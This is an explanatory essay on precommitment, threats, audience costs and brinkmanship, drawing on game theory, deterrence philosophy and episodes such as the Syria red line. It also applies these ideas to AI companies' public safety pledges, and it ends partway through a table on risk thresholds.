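# When precommitment backfires: threats, brinkmanship and mistaken pledges in AI policy and industry

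## How binding oneself in advance can help, and what that depends on

Precommitment is a step that someone takes now to remove or penalize one of their later options. A smoker who distrusts his own resolve might go on holiday deep in the woods without cigarettes, and an army might burn the bridge behind it to show its enemy that it cannot retreat. Economists, philosophers and students of nuclear strategy have studied both motives since the 1950s, in settings that include wage talks, central banking, constitutions and deterrence.

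The AI industry has since adopted the practice. Frontier AI companies, of which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known, train models that are among the most capable yet built. They publish safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards they will apply at each level of model capability. A framework can include a pledge to hold a model back until those safeguards exist.

### Intentions, promises, threats and bluffs

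An intention alone isn't binding. A guest who intends to leave a party at ten can stay until two without penalty. A promise is a declared intention to do something the other side wants, often in return for something. A threat is a declared intention to do something that harms the other side, and usually oneself, if the other side does not comply. Either becomes a precommitment only when the speaker adds something that makes it impossible to back out or leaves them worse off if they do.

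The economist Thomas Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, used the word "threat" only for acts that the speaker would rather not carry out. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, because he would want to call them anyway. If he says he will shoot, he is making a threat, and the trespasser has reason to wonder whether he means it. The political scientist Branislav Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, points out that a threat burdens its maker when it fails, since only then does it have to be carried out, while a promise does so when it succeeds and has to be kept.

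Promises need to be binding as much as threats do. Textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the legal privileges of corporations, and *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) explains that this right is useful because a firm that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract. Schelling also describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner. The prisoner would gladly promise never to inform on him, but neither can find a way to make the promise binding.

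Someone who precommits changes his incentives and shows the other side the change, whereas a bluffer hides them. In Schelling's example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. If he just says that $16,000 is his limit, the seller may not believe him. Suppose he instead makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000, and forfeits $5,000 if he does. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. His limit really is $16,000, and he can prove it by showing the seller the contract. Schelling noted that the seller could still offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, though this would be harder if the bet were with dozens of people.

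### The driver without a steering wheel

Chicken is a game in which each side wants the other to give way and both do worst if neither does. In the usual story, two drivers speed toward each other down the middle of a road. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B swerves | B drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **A drives on** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

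Each driver wants to do the opposite of what the other does. A does better by driving on if B swerves (4 against 3), and by swerving if B drives on (2 against 0). So there are two outcomes in which neither driver would gain by changing only their own choice, one where only A swerves and one where only B does. The payoffs don't determine which of the two will occur.

In a third equilibrium, both drivers choose at random. If B drives on with probability *p*, A earns an average of 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p* = 3 − *p* by swerving and 4(1 − *p*) by driving on. These are equal when *p* is 1/3. If both drive on with that probability, each can expect 8/3, or about 2.67, and they crash one time in nine.

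Now A pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window while B watches. B knows that A can no longer swerve, which eliminates the top row of the table. B can now get 2 by swerving or 0 by crashing, so B swerves and A gets 4.

A has gained by having fewer options. A did not need to have less to lose in a crash than B; Schelling argued against the common idea that a threat works only if it would hurt the other side more. A's move leaves only B able to prevent the crash. Schelling compared this to the "last clear chance" doctrine in accident law, which recognises that one party may still be able to prevent an accident after the other no longer can.

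A weaker device may not work. Suppose A keeps the wheel but will owe a fine for swerving. If B drives on, A gets 0 by crashing and 2 minus the fine by swerving, so A prefers to crash only if the fine exceeds 2. With a fine of 1, A would still swerve and B can work that out, so A has only lowered its own payoff from swerving. Schelling said of penalties in general that one that is too small is simply a loss.

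Slantchev runs a similar calculation on a crisis between two states, in which winning is worth 1, backing down −1, the status quo 0 and disaster −5. If neither side can commit itself, each escalates 20% of the time, disaster follows in 4% of crises, and each side's expected payoff is −0.2. If one side can commit itself first by burning its bridge, the other backs down and the committed side gets 1. This result depends on a big assumption, that only one side has a bridge to burn.

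### Ways of binding oneself

Few negotiators have an equivalent of the steering wheel that a driver can throw away, but Schelling describes other ways to commit oneself. The simplest is still to remove the option of backing down, as a driver does by going too fast to stop. Slantchev's historical example is Hernán Cortés, who beached his ships in Mexico so that his soldiers could not sail home. Someone who cannot remove an option can attach a penalty to using it, as the house buyer does with his bet.

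A person can also commit himself by handing the choice to an agent with different incentives. A motorist who threatens to sue after an accident may well not bother. His insurance company must protect its reputation for suing because it will face later accidents, so the same threat is more believable from the company. American negotiators get a similar benefit from Congress if a statute fixes their position and everyone can see that Congress will not reconvene in time to change it.

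Negotiators can also bind themselves by staking their reputations. Schelling observed that before wage talks, union officials who expect an offer of $1.60 may persuade their members that management could pay $2 and that only incompetent negotiators would settle for much less. Management then faces people who would lose their positions if they conceded. The tactic needs publicity, because the audience has to know both the opening demand and the final settlement. It also leaves ways to retreat. A party can look for an interpretation of its old position that fits the new one, or swap part of the wage for fringe benefits so that nobody can compare the two figures.

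Schelling thought it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to commit themselves. Governments and companies can rarely eliminate an option outright, so most of their public pledges depend on reputation, and sometimes also on a legal penalty.

### Protection against one's own later choices

The other motive for precommitment is to restrain one's own later behavior, which can be useful even without an opponent. In the *Odyssey*, the goddess Circe warns Ulysses about the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He wants to hear it anyway, so he plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore his later pleas. In *Ulysses Unbound*, the political economist Krzysztof Pelc (2026) says he likes to ask his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. The answer is fairly easy in the myth because a goddess has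 told the earlier Ulysses what the song will do to him, but most people who bind themselves in advance have no such source.

In *Ulysses Revisited*, the opening chapter of *Ulysses Unbound*, the political theorist Jon Elster (2000) says people bind themselves to protect against passion, changes in their preferences, and time inconsistency. A plan is time-inconsistent if it looks best today but won't when the time comes to carry it out. Most of the methods he describes are Schelling's, but Elster adds delay, where people arrange for a temptation to take longer to get, and ignorance, where they keep themselves from learning that it is there.

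Time inconsistency can arise even without weakness of will. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott illustrated this with a flood plain in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A government wants nobody to build on the plain and says it won't put up dams or levees for anyone who does. But once houses are there, its best choice is to protect them. People foresee this and build, so the government ends up paying for levees to protect houses it never wanted. A law against building on the plain would have prevented both the houses and the expense.

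Their longer example is inflation. Unemployment in the model is

*u* = λ(*x*ᵉ − *x*) + *u*\*

where *x* is inflation, *x*ᵉ is the inflation that people expect, *u*\* is the natural rate of unemployment and λ is a positive constant. Only inflation above what people expect lowers unemployment. Kydland and Prescott draw the government's preferences as curves, but a simple formula brings out the same trap: let the government minimise a cost of ½*x*² + *bu*, where *b* is the weight it puts on unemployment. Once people have formed their expectations, *x*ᵉ is a fixed number, and the government's best choice is *x* = *b*λ. People know that, so they expect *b*λ from the start. Nobody is surprised, unemployment stays at *u*\*, and the country has inflation of *b*λ with nothing to show for it. A government that had no power to inflate would have the same unemployment and stable prices.

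Kydland and Prescott write that the problem is "not due to myopia". The government they describe takes the whole future into account at every step, but it cannot change expectations that people have already formed. The committee that awarded them the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics described the problem as fundamental to many policy decisions, including those on tax rates.

As with the steering wheel, a rule against inflation helps only if people hear of it and believe it, because the whole benefit comes through what they expect. But Ulysses' ropes would have held him just as well if the Sirens had never noticed them.

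Many writers have seen constitutions as ropes of this kind, which a society ties around itself in a calm moment. Elster's chapter on constitutions, *Ulysses Unbound*, quotes Spinoza making the comparison and citing the Persian kings, who had no power to repeal an established law, as an example. Elster once leaned towards this view, but in his *Preface and Acknowledgments* he credits the historian Jens Arup Seip with changing his mind. Seip had objected that "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster finds this too stark, but he now thinks Seip was closer to the truth than those who treat constitutions as essentially self-binding. He adds that even Ulysses stopped the rowers' ears as well as having himself tied up.

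Many commitments besides constitutions bind people other than those who make them. A majority that entrenches a law mostly binds the next majority, and a company that asks a legislature to make the company's own rule compulsory is trying to bind its competitors as well as itself. Neither is necessarily sinister, but both change who bears the harm if the rule turns out badly, and people who expect others to bear it have less reason to check the rule carefully first.

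### Five conditions for a gain

Precommitment helps against an opponent only if it is made first and the other side sees it, believes it and can still respond. Whoever makes it also has to be right about the future, whether they are guarding against their own temptation, as Ulysses did, or trying to make an opponent back down, as drivers do in a game of chicken.

Committing first matters because the same move in Chicken can win or lose, depending on what the other driver has already done. If A throws out his steering wheel after B has thrown out hers, A gets a payoff of 0 instead of the 2 he would have got by swerving. Schelling imagined a culture in which saying "cross my heart" makes any offer absolutely final. The first person to make such an offer wins, unless people bargain by letter and two final offers cross in the post, in which case neither side can back down.

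Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* is the standard example of why a commitment must be visible to the other side. An American general launches an unauthorised nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. To stop anyone from undoing it, he seals off his base, cuts its communications, keeps the recall code secret and finally kills himself, which the game-theory course notes *Dr Strangelove Discussion* call the ultimate irreversible commitment. The Soviets have built a doomsday device that will contaminate the whole atmosphere if an atomic bomb explodes on their territory, but the Americans don't know it exists.

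Nobody can call off the doomsday device in *Dr. Strangelove*, so the commitment behind it is real, but the Soviets have kept it secret. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) reproduces the exchange in which Strangelove demands to know why, and the ambassador explains that it was to be announced at the Party Congress on Monday because the Premier loves surprises. Until it is announced, the device deters nobody, yet it would still go off if triggered. Lindley (2009) concludes more generally that a threat creates no fear if nobody has communicated it.

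A commitment can work even if the other side is far from certain that it will be kept. In the table above, B does better by swerving if B thinks the chance that A will drive on is above one in three. If a crash is worth −7 to B instead of 0, the chance only has to be above one in ten. This is part of the appeal of terrible threats, although Schelling cautioned that a threat can be so large that nobody believes it.

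Even a real commitment can be disbelieved. Slantchev's example is a leader used to totalitarian government who refuses to accept that Congress meaningfully constrains an American president. Vague terms can also make a commitment hard to believe. In 1950 the Economic Cooperation Administration, the American agency behind the Marshall Plan, said that it would give larger allotments to countries with especially sound policies and smaller ones to countries without. Because it had not fixed the base figures, nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything, and Schelling reports that the plan "suffered from implausibility".

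Commitment also works only if the other side is able to back down. In a game of chicken, throwing away the steering wheel doesn't help A if B's steering has jammed. Schelling wrote that an enemy needs "some tolerable recourse" to keep him from reacting like a trapped lion, and he listed demanding more than the other side can concede as a standing risk of commitment. Slantchev cites Xenophon, who saw on his march across Persia that a general should leave his opponents a way out, because they will take it when things get tough. The Trojans in the *Iliad* did the opposite when they kept trying to burn the invading army's ships, even though they wanted that army to sail home.

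Ulysses' ropes help him only because Circe is right about the Sirens and the ship meets no other danger on the way. If it had struck a rock, he would have gone down tied to the mast. Kydland and Prescott mostly avoid the problem of unforeseen events. They argue for rules even when the policymaker knows the size and timing of every effect, and where chance matters, their rule can specify an action for each observable circumstance. Nobody drafting a real pledge can list every circumstance, so the drafter gives up some power to act on later news along with the power to give in to temptation.

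## Threats that fail, and the choice between carrying them out and backing down

A well-made threat can still fail. The other side may misread it, have less to lose than expected, or decide to take the risk. The maker must then either carry out the threat, which hurts both sides, or back down publicly. Someone whose promise fails to persuade doesn't face this choice, because he owes nothing.

In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), the philosopher David Gauthier illustrates the difference with two stories about farmers. In the first, a farmer's crops are ready a week before his neighbor's, and both would do better by harvesting together. The neighbor will help if he expects help in return, but the farmer is about to retire to Florida and will gain nothing by returning the help once he has received it. In the second, the two farms share a lane to the public road. The neighbor, who lives further along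 it, plans to stop doing his share of the upkeep because he expects the farmer, who needs the lane anyway, to maintain it alone. The farmer threatens to let it fall apart.

The numbers below rank the outcomes for the farmer, from 3 (best) to 1 (worst).

| | Promise to help with the harvest | Threat to abandon the lane |
|---|---|---|
| **He says nothing** | 1 (harvests alone) | 2 (maintains the lane alone) |
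| **It works and he keeps his word** | 2 (both help) | 3 (both maintain the lane) |
| **It works and he breaks his word** | 3 (gets help, gives none) | does not arise |
| **It fails and he carries it out** | does not arise | 1 (no lane) |
| **It fails and he backs down** | does not arise | 2 (maintains the lane alone) |

Keeping the promise gives him 2 when he could have 3, but without the promise he would have had 1. Carrying out the threat leaves him with 1, and he would have had 2 without making it.

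A threat that works never has to be carried out, so the person making it has little reason to keep it small. Suppose that, compared with saying nothing, he would be better off by *g* if the threat succeeded and worse off by *c* if it failed and he carried it out. If *p* is the chance of success, the threat is worth making when *pg* > (1 − *p*)*c*. If *g* is ten times *c*, any chance above one in eleven is enough. As Gauthier points out, he may then make the threat even though he expects to have to carry it out.

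The calculation assumes that he would carry out the threat. If he secretly plans to back down, he seems to lose little if the threat fails, but a neighbor who can tell what he intends won't believe it. So it seems he must sincerely intend to do something that he will have every reason not to do when the time comes.

### The argument for carrying out a failed threat

Philosophers worked on this problem mostly with nuclear weapons in mind. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Gregory Kavka (1978) imagined a nation that can probably prevent a terrible and unjust attack only by intending to retaliate against innocent people. The intention would very likely work, and the retaliation would not do much more harm than the attack. But if the attack came anyway, the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, because its own people would already be dead and it would be killing millions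 of civilians who had no part in the decision. The nation could not rely on a bluff, because spies or leaks would probably expose it.

Kavka argued that it would be right for this nation to form the intention and wrong to act on it. He assumed that when enormous harm and serious injustice are at stake, one should do whatever has the best expected results, as long as this carries only a small risk of doing something inherently evil. His conclusion contradicts the principle that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong, which he found at least implicit in Aquinas, Kant and Bentham, among others. He thought the principle plausible because an intention usually matters only through the act it leads to. But a deterrent intention also affects what other people do, and if it succeeds, there is no occasion to act on it.

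A good and rational leader who sees all this still can't form the intention to retaliate, because he knows he would have conclusive reasons not to follow through. Kavka calls him "a captive in the prison of his own virtue". He could hand the decision to a vengeful subordinate or an automatic device, much as Schelling's motorist relies on his insurance company to sue. Otherwise, he would have to make himself a worse person, perhaps through reeducation. Kavka even concludes that a leader already vengeful enough to retaliate might do wrong by reforming.

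Gauthier at first thought that the prisoner could walk free. In *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984), he argued that retaliation would itself be rational, so a rational leader could intend it without corrupting himself. Duncan MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, reconstructs the reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. It is rational to do what one can expect to serve one's aims best.
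2. Forming a real intention to retaliate does this, because it will probably deter the attack and nothing less will.
3. So it is rational to form the intention.
4. If it is rational to form an intention, it is rational to act on it, unless circumstances have changed in some way that one had not allowed for.
5. The leader had allowed for the possibility that the threat would fail.
6. So if it does fail, it is rational to retaliate.

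Nearly all the dispute is about step 4. Gauthier supported it by saying that nobody can rationally intend an act they believe to be irrational. Kavka agreed but drew the opposite conclusion, that a rational leader can't intend to retaliate, however useful the intention would be, because retaliation is irrational.

The philosopher David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, rejected Gauthier's claim that anyone who accepts a deterrent policy can't consistently reject the actions it requires. He argued that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts, so he could call one right and the other wrong without contradicting himself. He found it sad that the right act might cause the wrong one. Derek Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, adds that a deterrent policy needs only the intention to retaliate in order to succeed,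 and that any actual retaliation is an unwelcome side effect.

MacIntosh reports an objection from Mark Vorobej, who grants Gauthier's whole approach, on which an act is rational if it comes from the most useful disposition one could have. The most useful disposition before an attack is to retaliate, but once the attack has happened, it is not to retaliate. A leader who can still choose should therefore change dispositions once deterrence has failed, and since he can foresee this, he can't sincerely intend to retaliate in the first place. Gauthier replied that the leader had already counted the risk of failure and would be counting it twice. MacIntosh disagrees, because when the leader first weighed that risk there was still a chance of deterring the attack, and now there is none.

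MacIntosh himself thinks retaliation can be rational, but for another reason. He argues that the leader should change his own preferences so that he would want to retaliate if attacked. This resembles Kavka's self-corruption, although MacIntosh thinks it is rationally required. A leader who retaliates after this change no longer wants to minimize harm, which was his reason for making the threat.

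Step 4 fails in an example that Parfit adapts from Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber sees him take it, realises that threats are now useless and prepares to leave. Meanwhile, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. It was rational to take the drug but irrational to burn the manuscripts, even though taking the drug led him to burn them. Parfit calls this rational irrationality.

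### Gauthier's narrower view

By 1994 Gauthier had given up his defense of carrying out failed threats. He still believed that a rational person sometimes does what is worse for her at the time, and he used another of Kavka's puzzles to show why. A rich scholar who is very good at reading intentions will pay you a million dollars at midnight if he believes you intend to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin will make you ill for a day, and you keep the money whether or not you drink it. Kavka thought that drinking would be irrational, and that a rational person therefore couldn't form the intention. Gauthier thought a rational person would drink the toxin, since she would still be far better off than if she had never formed the intention.

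His new test compares keeping a commitment with never having made one. The toxin drinker and the farmer who returns his neighbor's help both pass. The farmer who abandons the lane fails, because he ends up with 1 instead of 2. Threats normally fail, because by definition they commit their maker to something worse for him than tolerating the behavior he wants to prevent.

Gauthier also explains what was wrong with his earlier argument. A person who makes a threat believes it is her best course. When the threat fails, she learns that this belief was false, even if her estimate of the odds was reasonable. If she carries out the threat anyway, she ignores what she has learned. A person whose promise has worked does not learn that she was wrong, because she got what she wanted.

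The test can rule out a risky promise even when the person making it would gain on average. In another version of the harvest story, the farmer gets 5 if he harvests alone. If he and his neighbor help each other, he has an 80% chance of getting 8 and a 20% chance of getting nothing. Promising to return help is worth 6.4 to him on average, more than he gets alone. But if his luck is bad, keeping the promise leaves him worse off than if he had never made it, and under the test he should then break it. The only promise he can sincerely make is to help if his luck is good. That promise is worth 8 to the neighbor, who gets 9 by not helping, so they make no deal.

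Gauthier proposes judging policies instead of single commitments. A company might adopt a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices. One act of retaliation may lose money, even counting its effect on the company's reputation, but the company can still be better off than if it had never had the policy. Suppose the company makes ten threats. Nine succeed and gain 1 each, while the tenth fails and carrying it out loses 4. The policy has still gained 5 overall, so on Gauthier's view carrying out the tenth threat is rational.

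This doesn't work for what Gauthier calls an apocalyptic threat, one that would bring utter disaster on its maker if it failed. Suppose a threat gains its maker 5 if it works and loses her 1,000 if it fails, and it fails one time in a thousand. Its expected value is about 4, so it looks worth making. But if it fails, no plausible run of earlier gains will make up for losing 1,000. She would then do better to back down, and because she knows this in advance, she can't sincerely make the threat. Gauthier accepts that she may sometimes suffer for this, since a sincere apocalyptic threat might have saved her.

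### Promises without ruinous threats

Parfit doubts that a past benefit can justify a present disaster. He imagines two people on a desert island, neither of whom can hide his intentions. One has a bomb and has made himself a threat-fulfiller, someone who always carries out his threats, so he can force the other to work for him. The other escapes by becoming a threat-ignorer, someone it is pointless to threaten. Then the man with the bomb, in a momentary lapse, threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut.

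Gauthier once held that it is rational to act on any disposition that one had good reason to acquire. He accepted that this made it rational to refuse the coconut and die. He later required that the person also still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition had made his life go better. Parfit responds with a case in which ignoring threats had already saved the man's life once. On Gauthier's revised view, the man should still refuse, even if a rescue party has just landed on the beach.

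Gauthier could say instead that a disposition justifies an act only while having that disposition is good for the person. The man could then hand over the coconut. But the same reasoning would let someone break a promise when they could do so secretly, since being trustworthy would no longer be good for them at that moment. Parfit thinks Gauthier would then lose his argument for keeping promises.

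Parfit finished the paper in 1994 in response to earlier versions of Gauthier's view, but his objection also counts against the test of policies. If a policy of making threats once saved someone's life, she may be better off than she would have been without it, even if following it now kills her. Gauthier's limit on apocalyptic threats would not protect her. Parfit grants that talk of commitment has some appeal for promises but thinks it makes little sense for threats. He considers a deterrer who carries out a disastrous threat because her policy had depended on her willingness to do so, and asks, "why should she remain faithful now?"

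So an argument for keeping promises need not commit anyone to carrying out ruinous threats, as long as it relies on the promise having left its maker better off than silence would have. An argument that relies on step 4 does carry that commitment, because that step covers promises and threats alike. There is also a moral difference, which Gauthier deliberately leaves aside. If the farmer breaks his promise, the neighbor who has already helped with the harvest loses out, but nobody has grounds to complain if the farmer decides not to wreck the lane.

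Someone whose threat has failed may still have an ordinary reason to carry it out, because other people are watching. Lewis notes that the paradox of deterrence disappears if retaliation would serve some real purpose, as it might when someone has staked his reputation on it. He also lists ways to deter without a firm intention to retaliate, such as leaving the outcome uncertain, which is how brinkmanship works. He thought the paradox had nothing to do with the deterrence that the United States actually practised, and that bringing it into public debate "contributes nothing but mischief".

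### What leaders lose by backing down

If reputation is the main reason to carry out a failed threat, it matters how much reputation a leader loses by backing down. The political scientist James Fearon gave this question its modern form in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). He argued that leaders who make public threats and then retreat suffer audience costs, meaning that they lose support at home. A leader who would lose much support by retreating has a reason to stand firm, and an opponent who knows this should take the threat more seriously. Audience costs act like the fine for swerving in a game of Chicken, which works only if it is large enough to change what the leader would do.

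Audience costs, the political penalties leaders face at home for backing down from a threat, are hard to observe because leaders who expect to incur them will try to avoid situations where they must. Kenneth Schultz made this point in *Looking for Audience Costs* (2001). Michael Tomz avoided the problem with an experiment, reported in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007). More than a thousand American adults read about a country that had invaded its neighbor. In one version, the president said that the United States would stay out, and it did. In another, he threatened to push the invaders back and then did nothing. About half of respondents disapproved of the president after the empty threat, compared with a third when he had said the country would stay out, a difference of 16 percentage points.

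America stayed out of the war in both versions, so the gap comes from the threat and the retreat. The effect is sizeable, but readers of a short story about an imaginary crisis have little else to judge the president by. They have no party loyalties to a real leader, and nobody offers them an excuse for the president's retreat.

*When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012), by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, reports survey experiments with American adults that varied the president's party, his explanation for backing down and the reaction of other politicians. The president lost considerably less support if he said that new information had changed his mind about the national interest. His party made little difference. This finding helps a leader who wants to back down from a bad threat, but it weakens the theory that threats are credible because leaders lose support when they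 back down. An opponent who expects the president to cite new information has less reason to believe his threat.

In *Decomposing Audience Costs* (2016), Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger asked why people disapprove of a president who makes an empty threat. The president who backed down in Tomz's experiment had both threatened force and broken his word, while the president who stayed out had done neither. To separate the two effects, Kertzer and Brutger added a president who made the threat and carried it out. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% approve of staying out, 50% of threatening and fighting, and 40% of threatening and retreating. An empty threat then lowers approval by 20 points, 10 for belligerence and only 10 for inconsistency.

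Kertzer and Brutger found that people penalized leaders both for threatening force and for backing down, and that earlier experiments had probably overstated how much people care about consistency. Doves and liberals mainly disliked the threat of force, while hawks and conservatives were more inclined to punish a leader for not following through. A president whose supporters are mostly doves may therefore gain little credibility from a public threat, since they would be relieved if he dropped it.

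In *The Cost of Empty Threats: A Penny, Not a Pound* (2011), Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders seldom made threats clear enough to trap them, because they wanted to keep their options open. Voters cared more about whether a policy was good than whether it matched what the leader had said. When voters did care about national honor, they cared regardless of whether the leader had made an explicit threat. Authoritarian opponents often didn't see a democratic leader as trapped.

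The archival and experimental findings conflict less than they seem to. Tomz measured how the public reacts when a leader makes a clear threat and then clearly backs down, and Snyder and Borghard found that leaders usually avoid doing either. Schultz's point leaves open the possibility that leaders avoid both because they fear public disapproval. But the theory was supposed to explain how leaders make threats believable, and disapproval that leaders routinely avoid can't explain much of that.

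### The commitment trap

A leader may also feel bound by a threat for reasons other than voters. In September 1962, President Kennedy warned publicly that the gravest issues would arise if the Soviet Union placed offensive missiles in Cuba. When he learned in October that the missiles were there, he told his advisers he should have said the month before that the United States didn't care. Because he had said the opposite, he thought doing nothing would increase the danger.

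Scott Sagan gave this problem its name in *The Commitment Trap* (2000), which argues that the United States should not use nuclear threats to deter chemical and biological attacks. Such a threat may make an attack less likely, but if one comes anyway, the president will feel more pressure to use nuclear weapons because of the threat. Suppose, for illustration, that a threat cuts the chance of a chemical attack from 10% to 5% but raises the chance of a nuclear response to one from 5% to 20%. The overall chance of a nuclear response then doubles, from 0.5% to 1%. A threat can therefore be a mistake even if it makes an attack less likely.

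The main historical evidence comes from the Gulf War. In January 1991, President George H. W. Bush wrote to Saddam Hussein that Iraq would pay "a terrible price" if it used chemical or biological weapons, supported terrorism or destroyed Kuwait's oil fields. American officials deliberately left open whether this meant nuclear retaliation, although Bush had privately decided against it. Iraq didn't use its chemical weapons, and some senior Iraqis later said they had held back because they feared a nuclear response.

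Supporters of nuclear ambiguity take this as a success. Sagan was more doubtful. Iraqi officials had their own reasons to explain their restraint that way, and the same letter did not stop Iraqi troops from setting more than 600 oil wells on fire. Bush escaped the trap because he had been bluffing and Iraq never tested the most important part of the bluff. He and his advisers then revealed the bluff in their memoirs, so a later president might have to intend to carry out the same threat to make it believable.

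### The red line in Syria

Barack Obama's threat to Syria is a better test of what happens when an opponent ignores a warning. When a reporter asked him about Syria's chemical weapons in August 2012, he said that seeing "a whole bunch" of them moving around or being used would cross a red line for the United States and change his calculus. He didn't say how many weapons that meant or how he would respond.

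A year later, on August 21, 2013, a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta killed more than 1,400 people by the American government's count. Obama prepared air strikes. The British House of Commons voted 285 to 272 against taking part, and two days later Obama announced that he would ask Congress for authorization. He seemed likely to lose. Before the full House or Senate voted, Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons, and Syria agreed. By June 2014 it had shipped out the last of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals.

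Critics, including Obama's former defense secretary Leon Panetta, argued that Obama damaged American credibility by drawing a line and failing to enforce it. Some of them blame the episode for Russia's seizure of Crimea the following year. That link is hard to establish, because the sudden fall of a friendly government in Ukraine also gave Russia a reason to act.

Others think that the threat worked, though late. It didn't prevent the attack on Ghouta, but Syria surrendered a stockpile that air strikes could not have safely destroyed, and probably would not have done so without the threat of bombing. But Syrian forces went on using chlorine, and in April 2017 they killed more than 80 people with sarin at Khan Shaykhun. President Trump then fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base.

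One can also read the episode as a commitment trap that Obama narrowly escaped. An offhand answer at a press conference had brought him close to a war he didn't want. He later told the journalist Jeffrey Goldberg that proving you are willing to bomb someone is about the worst reason to use force, and that he was proud of his decision.

Public opinion fits Snyder and Borghard's account better than the simple theory of audience costs. In a Pew survey from August 29 to September 1, 2013, around the time Obama turned to Congress, 48% of Americans opposed air strikes and 29% supported them. When he put the strikes on hold to pursue the Russian proposal, about two thirds approved. Most people evidently preferred that the president back down rather than start a war they disliked. But Obama got something in return for backing down, so the case is weak evidence of how they would have judged him if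 Syria had kept all its chemical weapons.

### From presidents to companies

AI companies also make threats and withdraw them. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply with the European Union's planned AI law but would stop operating in the EU if it couldn't. European politicians objected, and within two days he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. If he meant that compliance might be impossible, his original statement was closer to what Schelling calls a warning than to a threat. The retreat did OpenAI no obvious lasting harm, and the company announced an office in Dublin that September.

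The surveys measure how citizens judge a president over a hypothetical war, so they don't show how large such costs usually are. A company answers to customers, employees, investors and regulators, who want different things and punish in different ways. Many customers will never hear of a broken pledge, but a few senior researchers could do real damage by resigning over one. The penalty for belligerence probably doesn't apply at all to a company that promises to be careful, since it isn't threatening anyone with violence.

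The effect of new information seems more likely to carry over to companies, and it may be stronger for them. An opposition party and the press can question a president who says the facts have changed. But an AI company often holds most of the evidence about its own models, so outsiders struggle to tell whether its reason for changing course is good or merely convenient. Anthropic's retreat from its pledge to pause is a more direct test of this than any experiment about presidents.

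A pledge to hold back a dangerous model is a promise, but it resembles a threat in that the company gives up little unless it builds such a model without the promised safeguards, which it may hope never happens. It can therefore make a very demanding pledge with little immediate sacrifice. By Gauthier's test, the company should keep the pledge if doing so leaves it better off than if it had never made one, counting the trust and recruits the pledge has already brought in. The test becomes harder to meet as the company stands to lose more by pausing, and its rivals can see this too.

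## Brinkmanship: threats that leave the outcome partly to chance

Some threats, such as nuclear war over a limited dispute, are too terrible to be believed. Schelling proposed threatening a risk of disaster instead. Brinkmanship pressures an opponent by creating a shared risk of disaster that neither side fully controls. Schelling worked out the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* and returned to it in *Arms and Influence* (1966).

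Schelling gives the everyday example of two people in a rowing boat. If one says he will capsize it and drown them both unless the other rows, nobody will believe him. But he might be willing to rock the boat, since it will probably stay upright, and once he starts, the other has good reason to row.

### Why losing control makes the threat work

A government that says only that it may retaliate, and keeps the decision to itself, is being vague rather than practicing brinkmanship. The opponent will consider what the government would prefer to do after an attack, which is usually nothing. If the opponent then attacks and the government does nothing, it confirms the opponent's guess.

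Brinkmanship can end in disaster without anyone choosing it, so an opponent who is sure the other side doesn't want a war still has to worry about a false alarm or a panicking officer. The threat also keeps some of its force after an opponent has defied it safely. Schelling compares that opponent to someone who has survived one round of Russian roulette and has no reason to think the next will be safer.

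He imagined the purest form of the threat as a black box with a roulette wheel inside. The wheel spins once a day, and if the wrong number comes up, the box starts a total war. Its owner shows the opponent that only compliance will stop it. The more automatic the box is, the less the opponent can gain by waiting for the owner to lose his nerve.

Real governments have no such box, but Schelling thought their ordinary workings involved plenty of chance. A hurried decision may depend on who is in the room, which studies are finished and what an officer does with delegated authority. Schelling therefore pictured the brink as a curved slope that gets steeper toward the chasm. A man at the edge of a cliff is safe unless he jumps, which his opponent knows he won't do, but on a slope he may slip. *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2019) quotes the version in *Arms and Influence*,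 where a climber "can credibly threaten to fall off accidentally by standing near the brink".

How much risk a threatener takes on depends on whether he wants to prevent something or undo it. A driver who parks across a road leaves the next driver to decide whether to crash. To make the parked driver move, the second driver has to put himself on course for a collision. Threats meant to undo something therefore tend to put both sides in danger immediately and keep them there until the opponent complies.

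### How much risk to run

Suppose the opponent would lose 10 by giving way and 100 in a disaster. If it refuses, disaster follows with probability *q*, so it expects to lose 100*q*. It will give way only if 100*q* is more than 10, so *q* must be above 0.1.

The threatener gains 10 if the opponent gives way and loses 200 in a disaster. A share *h* of opponents will never give way, and the threatener can't tell in advance which sort it faces. On average the threat is worth

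10(1 − *h*) − 200*hq*

and this is positive only if *q* is below 10(1 − *h*)/(200*h*).

| Share of opponents that never give way (*h*) | Risk needed to move the others | Highest risk worth running |
|---|---|---|
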